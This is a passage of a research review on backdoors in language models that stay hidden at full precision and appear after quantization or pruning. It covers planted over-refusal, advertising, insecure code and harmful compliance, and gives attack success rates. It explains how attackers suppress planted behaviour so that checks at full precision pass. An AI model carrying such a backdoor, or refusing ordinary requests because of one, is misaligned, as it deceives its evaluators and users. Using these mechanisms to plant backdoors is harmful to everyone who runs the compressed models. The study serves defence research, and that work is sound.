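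Researchers who study backdoors have often hoped that quantization would remove them. *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, includes 4-bit quantization among its defences on the assumption that lower precision disrupts the backdoor. Some of the best evidence on whether ordinary poison survives quantization therefore comes from papers that use it as a simple defence to compare with their own.

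*CleanGen* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested the McDonald's attack from AutoPoison by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on 52,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned, and then quantizing it to 4 bits. After quantization, the share of answers that mentioned McDonald's fell from 20% to 14%. Average answer quality on MT-Bench fell only slightly, from 6.10 to 5.97.

This appears to be the only direct test of either target behaviour with no trigger and no attempt to exploit quantization. It tested one model in one unspecified 4-bit format. The paper follows Shu and colleagues' test procedure but doesn't state how many questions it used. A fall of 6 points would be well outside sampling error with 1,500 questions, but not with 200. The safest conclusion is that quantization left most of the advertising in place and did not strengthen it.

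Li and colleagues also quantized models with four other kinds of poison. Two came from Yan and colleagues' topical attacks. The other two were chat backdoors, which made the model help with a robbery if the user had also asked about banking.

| Attack | Success before quantization | Success at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| McDonald's mentions | 20% | 14% |
| Negative answers about Joe Biden | 35% | 38% |
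| Irrelevant line in Python code | 45% | 52% |
| Help with robbery, single message | 77% | 62% |
| Help with robbery, over two messages | 65% | 86% |

Attack success rose in three cases and fell in two, with an average change of only 2 points. A single row can be misleading, because success rose sharply in the last row but fell in the one above it.

There seems to be no comparable test of an over-refusal attack without a trigger. The nearest evidence is in *CROW* (2024), which proposes a defence against backdoors and compares it with 4-bit quantization. The experiments used 500 poisoned instructions in the Alpaca dataset, just under 1% of the data, to make models refuse whenever a prompt contained a trigger. They covered five backdoor attacks, which differ in their triggers or in how they insert them. The table gives the average refusal rate on prompts with a trigger.

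| Model | Before quantization | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 84.1% | 39.5% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 90.1% | 65.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 85.3% | 83.3% |

(The paper prints 92.09% for the first average, but the five results above it give 84.1%.)

Quantization clearly weakened the attack on the smaller Llama model, where the refusal rate fell for all five backdoors. In the larger Llama model, much of the decline came from a single backdoor, whose rate fell from 90.9% to zero, while the average for the other four fell from 89.9% to 81.9%. Mistral's average hardly changed, but the rate for one of its backdoors rose from 58.3% to 94.2%. Across the three models, refusal rates fell in 11 of the 15 cases.

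These results may not apply to a model that refuses ordinary requests. A backdoor can fail after quantization because the model no longer recognizes the trigger, even if its tendency to refuse is intact. An attack without a trigger can't fail this way, so it might survive quantization better. But it also has to compete with every clean example in the training data, which could leave it weaker and easier to disrupt.

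Backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the weights seem less predictable. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that only three of the tested models produced the exact target output before compression, and that simple 4-bit rounding eliminated it in all three. The rounding was unusually crude because it used one scale for each whole matrix, so every weight smaller than a fourteenth of the largest became zero. The paper states explicitly that this result is not evidence that the models remained useful or that real quantizers would be as effective.

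*TrojanMaxxing* (2026) used a common quantization library to test edited models that process both images and text. One backdoor still worked 96% of the time at 4 bits. Other edited models lost the backdoor but also failed on clean inputs, even though the unedited originals still worked at the same precision. The paper concludes that quantization is not a reliable defence. Each test used only 50 samples, but that is enough to show that a backdoor can survive quantization.

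Quantization may also make an ordinary backdoor harder to find. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) tested two backdoored image classifiers and found attack success above 90% at both 8 and 4 bits. Of the detection tools it tried, only Neural Cleanse worked at full precision. It identified both models as backdoored at that precision but failed on their 8-bit versions. Two models are a very small sample, but a developer who scans only the quantized version could miss a backdoor that a scan of the original would have found.

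### Changes in refusal without an attacker

Quantization can also change how often an unattacked model refuses. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, the clean-tuned Gemma-2b refused 1.2% of questions at full precision, 0.2% in LLM.int8(), 2.0% in NF4 and 5.0% in FP4. With 1,500 questions, the rise to 5.0% is too large to be chance, and it may help explain why the attacked Gemma-2b refused most often in FP4. Phi-2 changed less, refusing 0.47% of questions at full precision and between 0.07% and 0.47% after quantization.

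In smaller studies, quantization doesn't shift refusal rates in a consistent direction. When Song and colleagues quantized the original Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to LLM.int8(), its refusal rate fell from 3.33% to 2.67%. In Seo and colleagues' experiment with the same model and format, it rose from 1.33% to 2.67%. If both used 150 questions, these are changes of one and two answers.

Larger changes can occur when a user quantizes the key-value cache, also called the attention cache, rather than the weights. As a language model writes, it stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in this cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The cache can take up a lot of memory in a long conversation, so some software compresses it by rounding the stored numbers.

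Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *The Channel Geometry of Refusal* (2026), studied this kind of quantization in eleven instruction-tuned models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. When the cache used very few bits, refusal behaviour could change abruptly while perplexity barely moved. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. A developer who judged the compressed model by its perplexity would probably not have noticed the lost refusals.

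The researchers trace the effect to where a model represents refusal internally. A few channels (positions in the lists of numbers that the model computes) often contain unusually large values, which a quantizer has to accommodate. The effect on refusal depends on whether the channels that carry it overlap with these outliers. The researchers developed a 20-prompt test to identify the problem, and the resulting method recovered up to 97% of the lost safety behaviour without retraining.

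Unlike an over-refusal attack, the change in Mistral-7B makes the model refuse less. It also comes from compressing the cache, while the attacks exploit the rounding of weights. Still, it shows that refusal can be more sensitive to compression than general ability. If a quantized model refuses a few percentage points more or less often than the original, a user has little reason to suspect sabotage. An increase of 25 points on harmless questions would be much harder to explain as an accident.

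## Experiments on GGUF, GPTQ and AWQ, the more complex quantization methods

The 2024 attack needs an exact interval for every weight, which an attacker can calculate only when the quantizer rounds by a fixed rule. GGUF, GPTQ and AWQ, which many people use instead, fit the rounding to the particular model. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Egashira and colleagues planted refusals and advertisements in GGUF's k-quants without exact intervals. Their advertisements rarely appeared in models quantized with GPTQ. A 2026 attack on GPTQ and AWQ relies on a different weakness.

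### Why exact intervals fail

K-quants come in five widths, from 2 to 6 bits per weight. A name such as Q4_K_M gives the number of bits, and a final S, M or L indicates how many layers get extra precision. The software groups the weights into superblocks of 256 and splits each superblock into blocks of 16 or 32. Each block has its own scale, the number that multiplies the allowed values. In the 2-, 4- and 5-bit formats, each block also has an offset, which the software adds to those values.

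A simple quantizer takes the scale from the largest weight in the block. A k-quant starts with a simple guess, tries slightly different scales, rounds the block with each one, and calculates which scale and offset would best fit the result. It keeps the combination with the smallest error, which in most formats is

Σ *w*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − (*sq*ᵢ + *m*))²,

where *x*ᵢ is an original weight, *q*ᵢ is the allowed value it rounds to, *s* is the scale and *m* is the offset. The factor *w*ᵢ makes errors in large weights count for more.

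The block in the earlier example has the weights 0.8, 0.31 and -0.07, and the allowed values are -1, -0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. If there is no offset and all errors count equally, the best scale is 0.764 instead of 0.8. The quantized weights are then 0.764, 0.382 and 0. The largest weight is slightly off, but the total squared error falls from 0.0130 to 0.0114.

Suppose the repair step moves the weight from 0.31 to 0.55, which is inside its exact interval of 0.20 to 0.60 under the simple quantizer.

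| Weights in the block | Quantized, scale from the largest weight | Quantized, fitted scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.31, -0.07 | 0.8, 0.4, 0 | 0.764, 0.382, 0 |
| 0.8, 0.55, -0.07 | 0.8, 0.4, 0 | 0.86, 0.43, 0 |

The simple quantizer gives the same result as before. With the fitted scale, the first weight changes from 0.764 to 0.86 after quantization, even though the attacker never touched it. Other weights can also round differently. For example, a weight of 0.2 rounds up to 0.382 at a scale of 0.764 but down to 0 at a scale of 0.86.

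The safe range for each weight therefore depends on the final values of the other weights in its block, and the repair step changes most of them at once. Freezing the largest weight no longer helps, because every weight in the block influences the scale.

Egashira and colleagues tried the older method on GGUF by fixing the largest and smallest weights in each block and calculating intervals as if the format used a fixed rule. The resulting Qwen2.5-1.5B model mentioned McDonald's in 0.1% of its answers both at full precision and in Q6_K, so the repair had removed the advertising from the quantized model too. With their new method, the rates were 0.2% at full precision and 50.1% in Q6_K.

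### Moving weights only towards their rounded values

The new method replaces the exact interval with a cautious guess. Each weight can move only between its original value and its quantized value. In the example, the weight 0.31 can rise as far as 0.382 but can't fall. Moving a weight toward its quantized value reduces the rounding error, so the quantizer will usually round it the same way again.

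If the weight moves all the way to 0.382, the best scale shifts only from 0.764 to 0.793. The scale could have ended up between 0.72 and 0.88 if the weight had been free to move anywhere in the old interval, from 0.20 to 0.60.

The method does not guarantee that the quantized model stays the same. Suppose two weights, -1 and 1, have to share one quantized value, which is 0. Moving them to -0.2 and 0.4 brings both closer to 0, but the value that best fits the new pair is 0.1. (This is true of squared errors. The original version of this example uses absolute errors, for which 0 and 0.1 fit equally well.)

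To save space, a k-quant stores each small block's scale as a rounded multiple of a number shared by the whole superblock, and it stores the offsets the same way. The attacker therefore fixes every weight in the small blocks that determine these shared numbers. In the remaining small blocks, the attacker fixes the largest and smallest weights. This leaves about 76% to 82% of the weights free to change.

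The researchers tested these precautions separately on Llama-3.1-8B. They estimated how often the repair might alter the quantized model by moving the weights at random within their intervals and counting how many quantized weights changed.

| Weights that the attacker fixes | Q5_K_M, weights changed | Q5_K_M, McDonald's mentions | Q6_K, weights changed | Q6_K, McDonald's mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
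| None | 91.4% | 1.7% | 1.6% | 57.1% |
| Largest and smallest in each small block | 93.8% | 3.1% | 7.5% | 65.2% |
| Blocks that set the shared numbers | 3.7% | 32.3% | 0.5% | 65.8% |
| Both | 5.3% | 84.6% | 1.7% | 80.5% |

Without any precautions, almost all the advertising disappears from the Q5_K_M model. The most effective precaution is keeping the blocks that set the shared numbers unchanged. If those numbers stay the same, rounding often removes small changes in a block's own scale. Q6_K tolerates changes better, perhaps because it has no offsets and so has fewer shared numbers that can change.

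The number of changed weights doesn't fully explain the results. In Q5_K_M, adding the second precaution raises the share of changed weights only from 3.7% to 5.3%, but mentions of McDonald's rise from 32.3% to 84.6%. Perhaps changes to the largest and smallest weights are especially disruptive because those weights set the range of their block.

Unlike in the 2024 attack, the repair step can affect a model quantized with k-quants, so hiding the behaviour may also weaken it after quantization. The loss seems modest if the attacker takes both precautions. Qwen2.5-3B mentioned McDonald's in 75.3% of answers with LLM.int8(), where the attacker can preserve the quantized model exactly, and in 66.5% with Q6_K. At 4 bits, the rate was 58.3% with the simple NF4 format and 59.9% with the more complex Q4_K_M.

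The cautious intervals are also wide enough to hide advertisements. With the two simple quantizers, they were a quarter to a third as wide as the exact intervals, but the full-precision model still mentioned McDonald's in at most 0.5% of answers. The wider, exact intervals did help with the insecure-code attack. Under LLM.int8(), 87.9% of the full-precision model's code was secure with exact intervals and 73.5% with cautious ones, both above the original model's 69.3%.

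### Results on Llama-3.1-8B

Egashira and colleagues used the same poisoned data from AutoPoison to attack Llama-3.1-8B, which is at least twice the size of the models in the earlier experiments on refusals and advertisements triggered by quantization. For each behaviour, they trained five models that each targeted one GGUF format and a sixth that targeted nine formats at once. The table gives the percentage of answers that showed the behaviour.

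| Format | Refusals, one target | Refusals, nine targets | McDonald's, one target | McDonald's, nine targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 1.4% to 1.7% | 1.6% | 0.6% to 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Q2_K | 29.3% | 26.6% | 48.5% | 25.1% |
| Q3_K_S | not tested | 21.1% | not tested | 23.9% |
| Q3_K_M | 25.3% | 24.6% | 78.1% | 57.9% |
| Q3_K_L | not tested | 31.7% | not tested | 62.1% |
| Q4_K_S | not tested | 24.0% | not tested | 79.1% |
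| Q4_K_M | 24.2% | 23.4% | 86.9% | 77.1% |
| Q5_K_S | not tested | 22.6% | not tested | 85.9% |
| Q5_K_M | 21.7% | 22.1% | 84.6% | 82.7% |
| Q6_K | 25.9% | 23.5% | 80.5% | 55.9% |

In the same nine formats, a version tuned on clean data refused less than 1% of requests and mentioned McDonald's in about 0.1% of answers.

An appendix to the paper gives much lower refusal rates than the table above, from 1.0% to 1.5%, for four formats in the nine-target attack. The MMLU and TruthfulQA scores in those four rows exactly match the advertising model's, so the refusal rates are probably that model's too. The rates in the table above are therefore more trustworthy.

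The attack had almost no effect on benchmark scores. At full precision, the attacked models scored 65.5 to 65.8 on MMLU, compared with 66.0 for the clean-tuned version. Scores were much lower in Q2_K, but by nearly the same amount for all the models, with the clean-tuned version at 52.3 and the attacked ones at 52.2 or 52.3. Someone who compared MMLU scores would have no reason to suspect the attacked models.

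These experiments started from a pretrained model without safety training. In a separate test, the researchers tried to make four small safety-trained models comply with harmful requests after quantization. When quantized to Q4_K_M, the attacked models gave harmful answers to between 75% and 94% of 300 such requests, compared with at most 15% at full precision. Safety training evidently doesn't stop the method, although this test did not try to plant refusals or advertisements.

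### One model for nine formats

Making one model work in several GGUF formats is harder than covering several fixed-rule quantizers. The exact intervals for fixed-rule quantizers always overlap, but the cautious intervals used for GGUF often have no useful overlap. If one format rounds a weight of 0.31 up to 0.38 and another rounds it down to 0.28, the first allows the weight only to rise and the second only to fall, so it can't change. Combining the intervals for all five bit widths left only 4.2% of the weights in Llama-3.1-8B free to change.

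They solved this by widening the intervals. If a weight is already close to its rounded value, it is probably near the middle of its safe range, so they let it move a little in both directions. They prove that the widened intervals never go beyond the exact ones for fixed-rule quantizers with evenly spaced allowed values, but they have no such proof for k-quants. Moderate widening left 38.6% of the weights free to move.

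Across the five formats that the researchers targeted with both the refusal and the advertising attack, the average refusal rate fell only from 25.3% to 24.0%, while mentions of McDonald's fell from 75.7% to 59.7%, with the largest losses in Q2_K and Q6_K. The two Qwen2.5 models also lost 23 to 25 percentage points in Q6_K, so the loss in that format was not an accident of one training run.

It is unclear why advertisements suffered more. The test with random movements doesn't explain it, because widening raised the share of changed weights in Q6_K from 1.7% to 5.4% but lowered it in Q2_K from 15.1% to 2.6%. The repair step moves many weights in a coordinated way, so the test may underestimate the damage.

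### Why advertisements appear more often than refusals

When the attack targeted a single format, Llama-3.1-8B advertised about three times as often as it refused. Part of the gap may come from how the behaviors were measured, since any mention of McDonald's counts as advertising, while a refusal counts only if it includes a reason. GGUF is probably not the main cause, because Gemma-2b also mentioned McDonald's about twice as often as it refused in the 2024 experiments, which used only simple quantizers.

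Song and colleagues reached a refusal rate of 86% with a simple quantizer by changing the attacker's training, so quantization doesn't limit the rate to 25%. Their method might also produce more refusals in GGUF models, but this needs testing because the repair step could remove some of the behaviour from a k-quant.

The size of the model seems to matter for advertisements but not for refusals. These are averages over Q4_K_M, Q5_K_M and Q6_K for models attacked one format at a time:

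| Model | Refusals | McDonald's mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 25.6% | 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.5% | 64.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.9% | 84.0% |

The largest model comes from a different family and was trained somewhat differently, so size may not be the only reason for its higher advertising rate. Still, the pattern resembles Shu and colleagues' results, in which larger OPT models mentioned McDonald's more often but did not consistently refuse more.

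One possible explanation is that an advertisement can appear anywhere in an answer, while the first few words often determine whether a model refuses. A model with a moderate tendency to advertise therefore has many opportunities to do so in a long answer, but one with a moderate tendency to refuse may start to answer normally and then continue. This would also fit the success of Song and colleagues' method, which makes the refusal more likely and the helpful answer less likely. However, these experiments do not test this explanation.

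Coarse rounding can also affect refusal and advertising in opposite ways. The most extreme case is Qwen2.5-3B, which 3-bit quantization badly damages even without an attack. The table shows results for the models aimed at nine formats.

| Format | Clean-tuned model, MMLU | Refusals after attack | McDonald's mentions after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3_K_S | 47.0 | 55.9% | 5.7% |
| Q3_K_M | 50.8 | 46.5% | 15.9% |
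| Q4_K_M | 64.4 | 20.0% | 49.2% |
| Q5_K_M | 64.4 | 24.3% | 69.7% |

The refusals in the table all come from one published model, so differences in the attacker's training can't explain why it refused more than twice as often at 3 bits. General damage to the model isn't enough to explain the increase either, since the clean-tuned version refused only about 2% of requests at 3 bits. This is some of the best evidence that rounding can strengthen a planted behaviour rather than only reveal it.

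The effect doesn't seem to be general, though. In the same experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 12.8% to 24.3% of requests at 3 bits and 20.9% to 27.5% at higher precision. Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear trend. Perhaps the damage to Qwen2.5-3B left it less able to write a full answer, so the excuses it had learned from the poisoned data became relatively more likely. The same damage may have made it harder for the model to work a brand name naturally into an answer.

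### Limited success with HQQ and GPTQ

Egashira and colleagues also tested their method, unchanged, on two other optimization-based quantizers, HQQ and GPTQ. HQQ, like the k-quants, uses only the model's weights. GPTQ also runs sample text through the model and chooses a rounding that keeps the model's internal outputs on that text close to the originals. The researchers attacked Qwen2.5-1.5B at 4 bits, training a separate model for each quantizer and behaviour.

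| Quantizer | McDonald's, full precision | McDonald's, quantized | Secure code, full precision | Secure code, quantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF | 0.3% | 40.2% | 89.2% | 12.5% |
| HQQ | 0.1% | 1.3% | 88.4% | 13.0% |
| GPTQ | 0.5% | 1.1% | 96.0% | 42.6% |

The advertisements almost disappeared with HQQ and GPTQ. The insecure-code attack worked about as well with HQQ as with GGUF. GPTQ weakened it, but the quantized model still wrote insecure code more than half the time. The experiment did not include refusals.

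The attack most likely failed because the repair step altered the quantized models too much. If an attacker quantized an advertising model with GPTQ before any repair, it would probably still advertise, because ordinary poisoned behaviour often survives 4-bit rounding. If so, HQQ and GPTQ made it harder to remove the advertising at full precision without also removing it from the quantized model, but did not block the advertising itself.

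The reason insecure code survived is less clear. Some evidence suggests that it tolerates changes to the quantized weights better than refusals and advertisements do. When the researchers widened the GGUF intervals as far as their method allowed, up to 26.7% of the quantized weights in Llama-3.1-8B changed in the random test. They found this much change acceptable for insecure code but too much for the other two behaviors. Something similar may have happened with HQQ and GPTQ, but the paper does not report how many weights changed there.

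Another possibility is that insecure code is closer to what the model already writes. Before the attack, about 20% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's code was insecure, while only 0.1% of its answers mentioned McDonald's. A small remnant of the attack might be enough to make the model write insecure code more often, but not to make it mention a restaurant in an answer about something unrelated. This is also conjecture, and it explains the GPTQ result better than the HQQ one, where the insecure-code attack kept almost its full strength.

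The repair for insecure code made two passes through its training data, and the repair for advertisements made one. All else being equal, the insecure code should have been more likely to disappear, so the length of the repair does not obviously explain the difference.

*Mind the Gap* concludes that complexity alone is not enough to protect a quantization method, and the GGUF results support this well. The HQQ and GPTQ results show that complexity can still stop a particular attack, at least on one small model, but not that either method is safe from an attack designed for it.

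### Using very large weights against AWQ, GPTQ and I-quants

*Widening the Gap* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, 2026) introduced an attack that does not require the attacker to estimate how far each weight can move. The attack targets GPTQ, AWQ and GGUF's I-quants, among other methods. AWQ uses sample text to find the weights that matter most and rescales them so that rounding harms them less. Unlike k-quants, I-quants also use sample text.

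The attack inserts the very large weights, or outliers, described earlier, which make the smaller weights in their block round to zero. Fitting the scale doesn't necessarily prevent this. Take the earlier case in which the attacker adds a weight of 8 to the block with 0.8, 0.31 and -0.07:

| Scale | Quantized weights | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.4, 0 | about 52 |
| 8 | 8, 0, 0, 0 | about 0.74 |

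The first quantized weight in each row started as 8. A scale of 0.8 preserves most of the block but gets this outlier badly wrong, so a quantizer that minimizes total error chooses the scale of 8 and erases the other three weights. Real methods measure error in more complicated ways, but Zhan and colleagues found that many share this weakness.

The attacker can predict which weights quantization will erase without knowing exactly how it will round the rest. In principle, they could train a model to misbehave and then suppress the misbehaviour with weights that the outliers will cause quantization to erase. The model would behave well at full precision and badly after quantization. Quantization would again reveal a behaviour that the attacker had hidden, but by erasing weights instead of undoing many small adjustments.

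Zhan and colleagues report high success rates in three attack scenarios against quantization methods on which earlier attacks had failed. Their abstract establishes that the attack works on AWQ, GPTQ and I-quants, but it does not give refusal or advertising rates for each quantizer. It therefore does not show whether the attack makes a model refuse more often under AWQ than the earlier attack did under GGUF.

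The claim that earlier attacks consistently failed against the more popular and sophisticated methods is also a little too broad. It fits the advertising results for HQQ and GPTQ, but the 2025 attack worked on k-quants, which are very popular, and more than halved the share of secure code under GPTQ.

Seo and colleagues' tests of this attack provide independent evidence that outliers can trigger hidden behaviour. However, the tests used LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4, so they do not address the claim about more complex quantizers.

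### When the person who quantizes the model is the attacker

In all these experiments, the person who quantizes the model is honest. *LLMQuA* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers an attack that takes place during quantization. The original model can be sound, with the backdoor added only when someone compresses it. A malicious volunteer could use this attack when converting a trusted developer's model, then upload the result.

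The attack builds on Chen, Zhang and colleagues' *Rounding Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, which plants a backdoor by manipulating how each weight is rounded, without poisoning any training data. That method was designed for smaller models. It does not transfer directly to large language models because the software that quantizes them typically processes one layer at a time, uses only a small amount of sample text, and does not calculate the gradients that would show an attacker how to change each weight.

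LLMQuA avoids these problems by editing what the model associates with particular tokens. The attacker picks a few pairs of source and target tokens and distorts the quantized weights so that the model treats each source token like its target. The attacker also adjusts the quantization within each layer to keep the model's other internal activity close to normal.

Chen and colleagues tested refusals but not advertisements. Their attack made models refuse more than 90% of the targeted queries, with a negligible average loss of general ability. They also tested content moderation, where the attack reduced accuracy by up to 67.91% on examples the model had previously classified correctly.

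The 90% figure isn't directly comparable with the refusal rate of about 25% for k-quants. Chen and colleagues count only queries that the attacker targeted, while the GGUF experiments measure refusals across ordinary questions of all kinds. The attacker in Chen and colleagues' work also has more control over the final weights, because they can edit the file that users run. Checking the developer's full-precision model wouldn't reveal the attack, because the attacker never changed that model.

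## Experiments on pruned models

Pruning gives an attacker another way to hide a behaviour until someone compresses the model. Egashira and colleagues (*Fewer Weights, More Problems*, ICLR 2026) placed the behaviour in weights that pruning would probably keep and cancelled it with weights that pruning would probably remove. Some of the pruned models refused nearly every request or mentioned McDonald's in nearly every answer, but the rates depended heavily on the pruning method.

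### How pruning methods choose weights

Each pruning method has its own scoring rule, and the user decides what share of the weights to remove. Magnitude pruning uses the absolute value of the weight as its score. Wanda also considers the inputs that the weight multiplies, which it measures by running some sample text, called calibration data, through the model. *Pruning for Protection* (2024) gives Wanda's score as

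*S*ᵢⱼ = |*W*ᵢⱼ| × ‖*X*ⱼ‖₂,

where *W*ᵢⱼ is the weight that connects input *j* to output *i*, and ‖*X*ⱼ‖₂ is the overall size of input *j* across the sample text.

Suppose four weights feed one output and the user wants to remove half of them.

| Weight | Size of its input | Magnitude score | Wanda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| -0.07 | 10 | 0.07 | 0.7 |
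| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Magnitude pruning removes -0.07 and 0.2. Wanda removes 0.31 and 0.2, because the large input makes the weight of -0.07 important.

If the inputs are unrelated to each other, SparseGPT's scores are roughly the squares of Wanda's, so it would choose the same two weights here. It then adjusts the remaining weights to keep the layer's output close to what it was before pruning.

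The methods also compare weights within different groups. Magnitude pruning ranks all the weights in a layer together, Wanda ranks the weights for each output separately, and SparseGPT compares weights within blocks of columns, typically 128 at a time. With Wanda or SparseGPT, users can choose 2:4 pruning, which removes two of every four consecutive weights. Some hardware runs the resulting models faster, but they lose more ability than if the same share of weights were removed without this pattern.

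### How the attack works

The attacker does not know which pruning method a user will choose, but the three methods tend to give low scores to the same weights. Egashira and colleagues therefore used only Wanda scores to predict which weights pruning would remove. In the injection step, they trained the bad behaviour into the highest-scoring half of the weights. In the repair step, they trained the model on good answers but changed only the lowest-scoring 5% of weights for refusals, or 1% for advertisements.

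In the example, the weights 0.8 and 0.2 both have inputs of size 1, and together they add 1.0 to the output when both inputs equal 1. If the injection step raises 0.8 to 0.9 and the repair step lowers 0.2 to 0.1, the total is still 1.0. Pruning then removes the smaller weight and leaves 0.9, whereas pruning a clean model would leave 0.8. The real attack spreads changes like this over many millions of weights.

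Pruning sets a weight to zero whatever its exact value, so the repair step does not have to keep each weight within a narrow interval, unlike in the attacks on quantization. The main risk for the attacker is that training makes a repaired weight important enough to survive pruning, but this was rare. In most cases, pruning removed more than 99% of the repaired weights, though SparseGPT's 2:4 pruning removed only 92% to 94%.

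### How often the pruned models misbehaved

Egashira and colleagues attacked instruction-tuned versions of five models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They pruned the models with the three methods available in vLLM, a popular program for running language models. The next two tables give the percentage of 1,500 Dolly questions on which each attacked model showed the target behaviour.

Refusals:

| Pruning | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
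|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Magnitude, 20% | 93.9 | 95.5 | 92.7 | 94.5 | 97.0 |
| Wanda, 20% | 93.7 | 93.0 | 91.1 | 92.4 | 95.2 |
| Wanda, 50% | 98.4 | 97.3 | 97.2 | 97.6 | 95.5 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 96.3 | 63.2 | 78.7 | 98.8 | 95.4 |
| SparseGPT, 20% | 51.3 | 70.4 | 78.8 | 75.3 | 25.1 |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 67.8 | 78.3 | 98.7 | 87.1 | 44.6 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 40.9 | 21.4 | 47.9 | 57.7 | 18.7 |

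Mentions of McDonald's:

| Pruning | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Magnitude, 20% | 92.2 | 94.3 | 61.5 | 82.2 | 78.7 |
| Wanda, 20% | 75.5 | 63.5 | 27.3 | 41.7 | 48.2 |
| Wanda, 50% | 99.5 | 98.8 | 96.6 | 97.0 | 98.8 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 62.5 | 93.2 | 96.1 |
| SparseGPT, 20% | 24.9 | 9.1 | 11.0 | 5.3 | 1.7 |
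| SparseGPT, 50% | 62.1 | 34.0 | 53.2 | 9.4 | 13.3 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 34.7 | 4.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 13.1 |

Under the same pruning settings, the clean models refused at most 8.7% of requests and mentioned McDonald's in at most 0.1% of answers.

The paper's abstract reports maximum rates of 98.7% for refusals, from OLMo pruned by 50% with SparseGPT, and 99.5% for advertisements (content injection), from Qwen pruned by 50% with Wanda. The appendix has slightly higher refusal rates, up to 99.5% for a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. Across the 35 pruned versions in each table, the median rate is 92.4% for refusals, with a low of 18.7%, and 61.5% for advertisements, with a low of 1.7%.

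The paper also states that success rates exceed 90% across all three pruning methods. This is true of refusals, at least for OLMo, but not of advertisements, for which the success rate with SparseGPT was at most 62.1% in these five models.

SparseGPT probably resists the attack because of its final adjustment, which is meant to reproduce the outputs of the published model. Because that model behaves well, the adjustment may restore part of the repair that pruning removed.

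The attack also worked on larger models. With the same training settings, a 14-billion-weight Qwen model refused 32% to 97% of requests after pruning, and the 32-billion-weight version refused 17% to 99.5%. Inserting advertisements was again less reliable than causing refusals. The 32-billion-weight model mentioned McDonald's in 97.9% of answers after Wanda removed 50% of its weights, but in only 0.6% after SparseGPT's 2:4 pruning.

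Pruning may strengthen the hidden behaviour as well as reveal it. When Egashira and colleagues increased Wanda pruning of Gemma from 20% to 50%, the share of repaired weights removed rose only from 99.6% to nearly 100%, but mentions of McDonald's rose from 41.7% to 97.0%. Perhaps the few repaired weights that survived at 20% were cancelling much of the behaviour. Alternatively, removing half of the model may have strengthened the behaviour because the attacker had placed it mainly in the other half. Pruning the model before its repair step would help distinguish these explanations.

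### Why the rates are not comparable with those for quantization

The median refusal rate of 92.4% is far above the roughly 25% typical of the same group's quantization attacks, but this doesn't show that pruning is more dangerous than quantization.

The biggest difference between the pruning and quantization experiments is probably the training data. Egashira and colleagues kept the 5,200 AutoPoison instructions but had GPT-4.1-mini write new answers, more of which were genuine refusals or mentioned McDonald's. The quantization experiments used the older data, and Song and colleagues got higher refusal rates than those experiments did by using a stronger attack.

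The models also differed. Both lines of research used Llama-3.1-8B, but the GGUF experiments started from the version without instruction tuning. The judges differed as well, which could affect the refusal rates. Differences in the test questions are the least likely explanation, since all the questions came from Dolly.

One experiment in the pruning paper tested 8-bit and 4-bit quantization on attacked Qwen models that had already undergone 2:4 pruning. With Wanda, the refusal rate was 96.3% before quantization, 96.3% at 8 bits and 95.7% at 4 bits, while the rate of McDonald's mentions was 81.9%, 81.3% and 77.0%. With SparseGPT, the rates rose in some cases and fell in others, by at most about 5 percentage points. Pruning had already removed the repair that hid the behaviour, so quantization had little left to reveal and did not consistently strengthen it.

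### What pruning costs in ability

The table below averages the five models' scores on five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, reasoning, programming and mathematics.

| Pruning | Clean models | Refusal attack | McDonald's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 | 65.4 | 65.3 |
| Magnitude, 20% | 64.0 | 63.1 | 62.4 |
| Wanda, 20% | 65.8 | 65.2 | 64.9 |
| Wanda, 50% | 52.6 | 50.1 | 48.5 |
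| Wanda, 2:4 | 35.1 | 33.1 | 31.0 |
| SparseGPT, 20% | 65.3 | 65.1 | 64.7 |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 52.7 | 51.3 | 51.2 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 36.8 | 35.3 | 33.7 |

Pruning causes most of the drop in average score. Before pruning, the attack barely lowered the average except in Mistral, where it fell from 58.2 to about 54.7. Removing 20% of the weights did little damage to clean models. Removing the same share with Wanda made every attacked model refuse more than 90% of requests, so general damage from pruning does not explain the refusals.

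The researchers left out magnitude pruning at 50%, saying it damages even clean models too much. That is true of Qwen, which scored zero in programming and mathematics. But clean versions of Gemma, Mistral and OLMo scored higher with it than with 2:4 pruning, which the researchers did test.

Benchmarks can also miss the attack after pruning. With Wanda at 20%, the Qwen model that refused 93.7% of Dolly questions still solved 76% of the mathematics problems and 64% of the programming tasks. The mathematics prompts included five worked examples, which may have led the model to continue the pattern instead of refusing.

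### Defences

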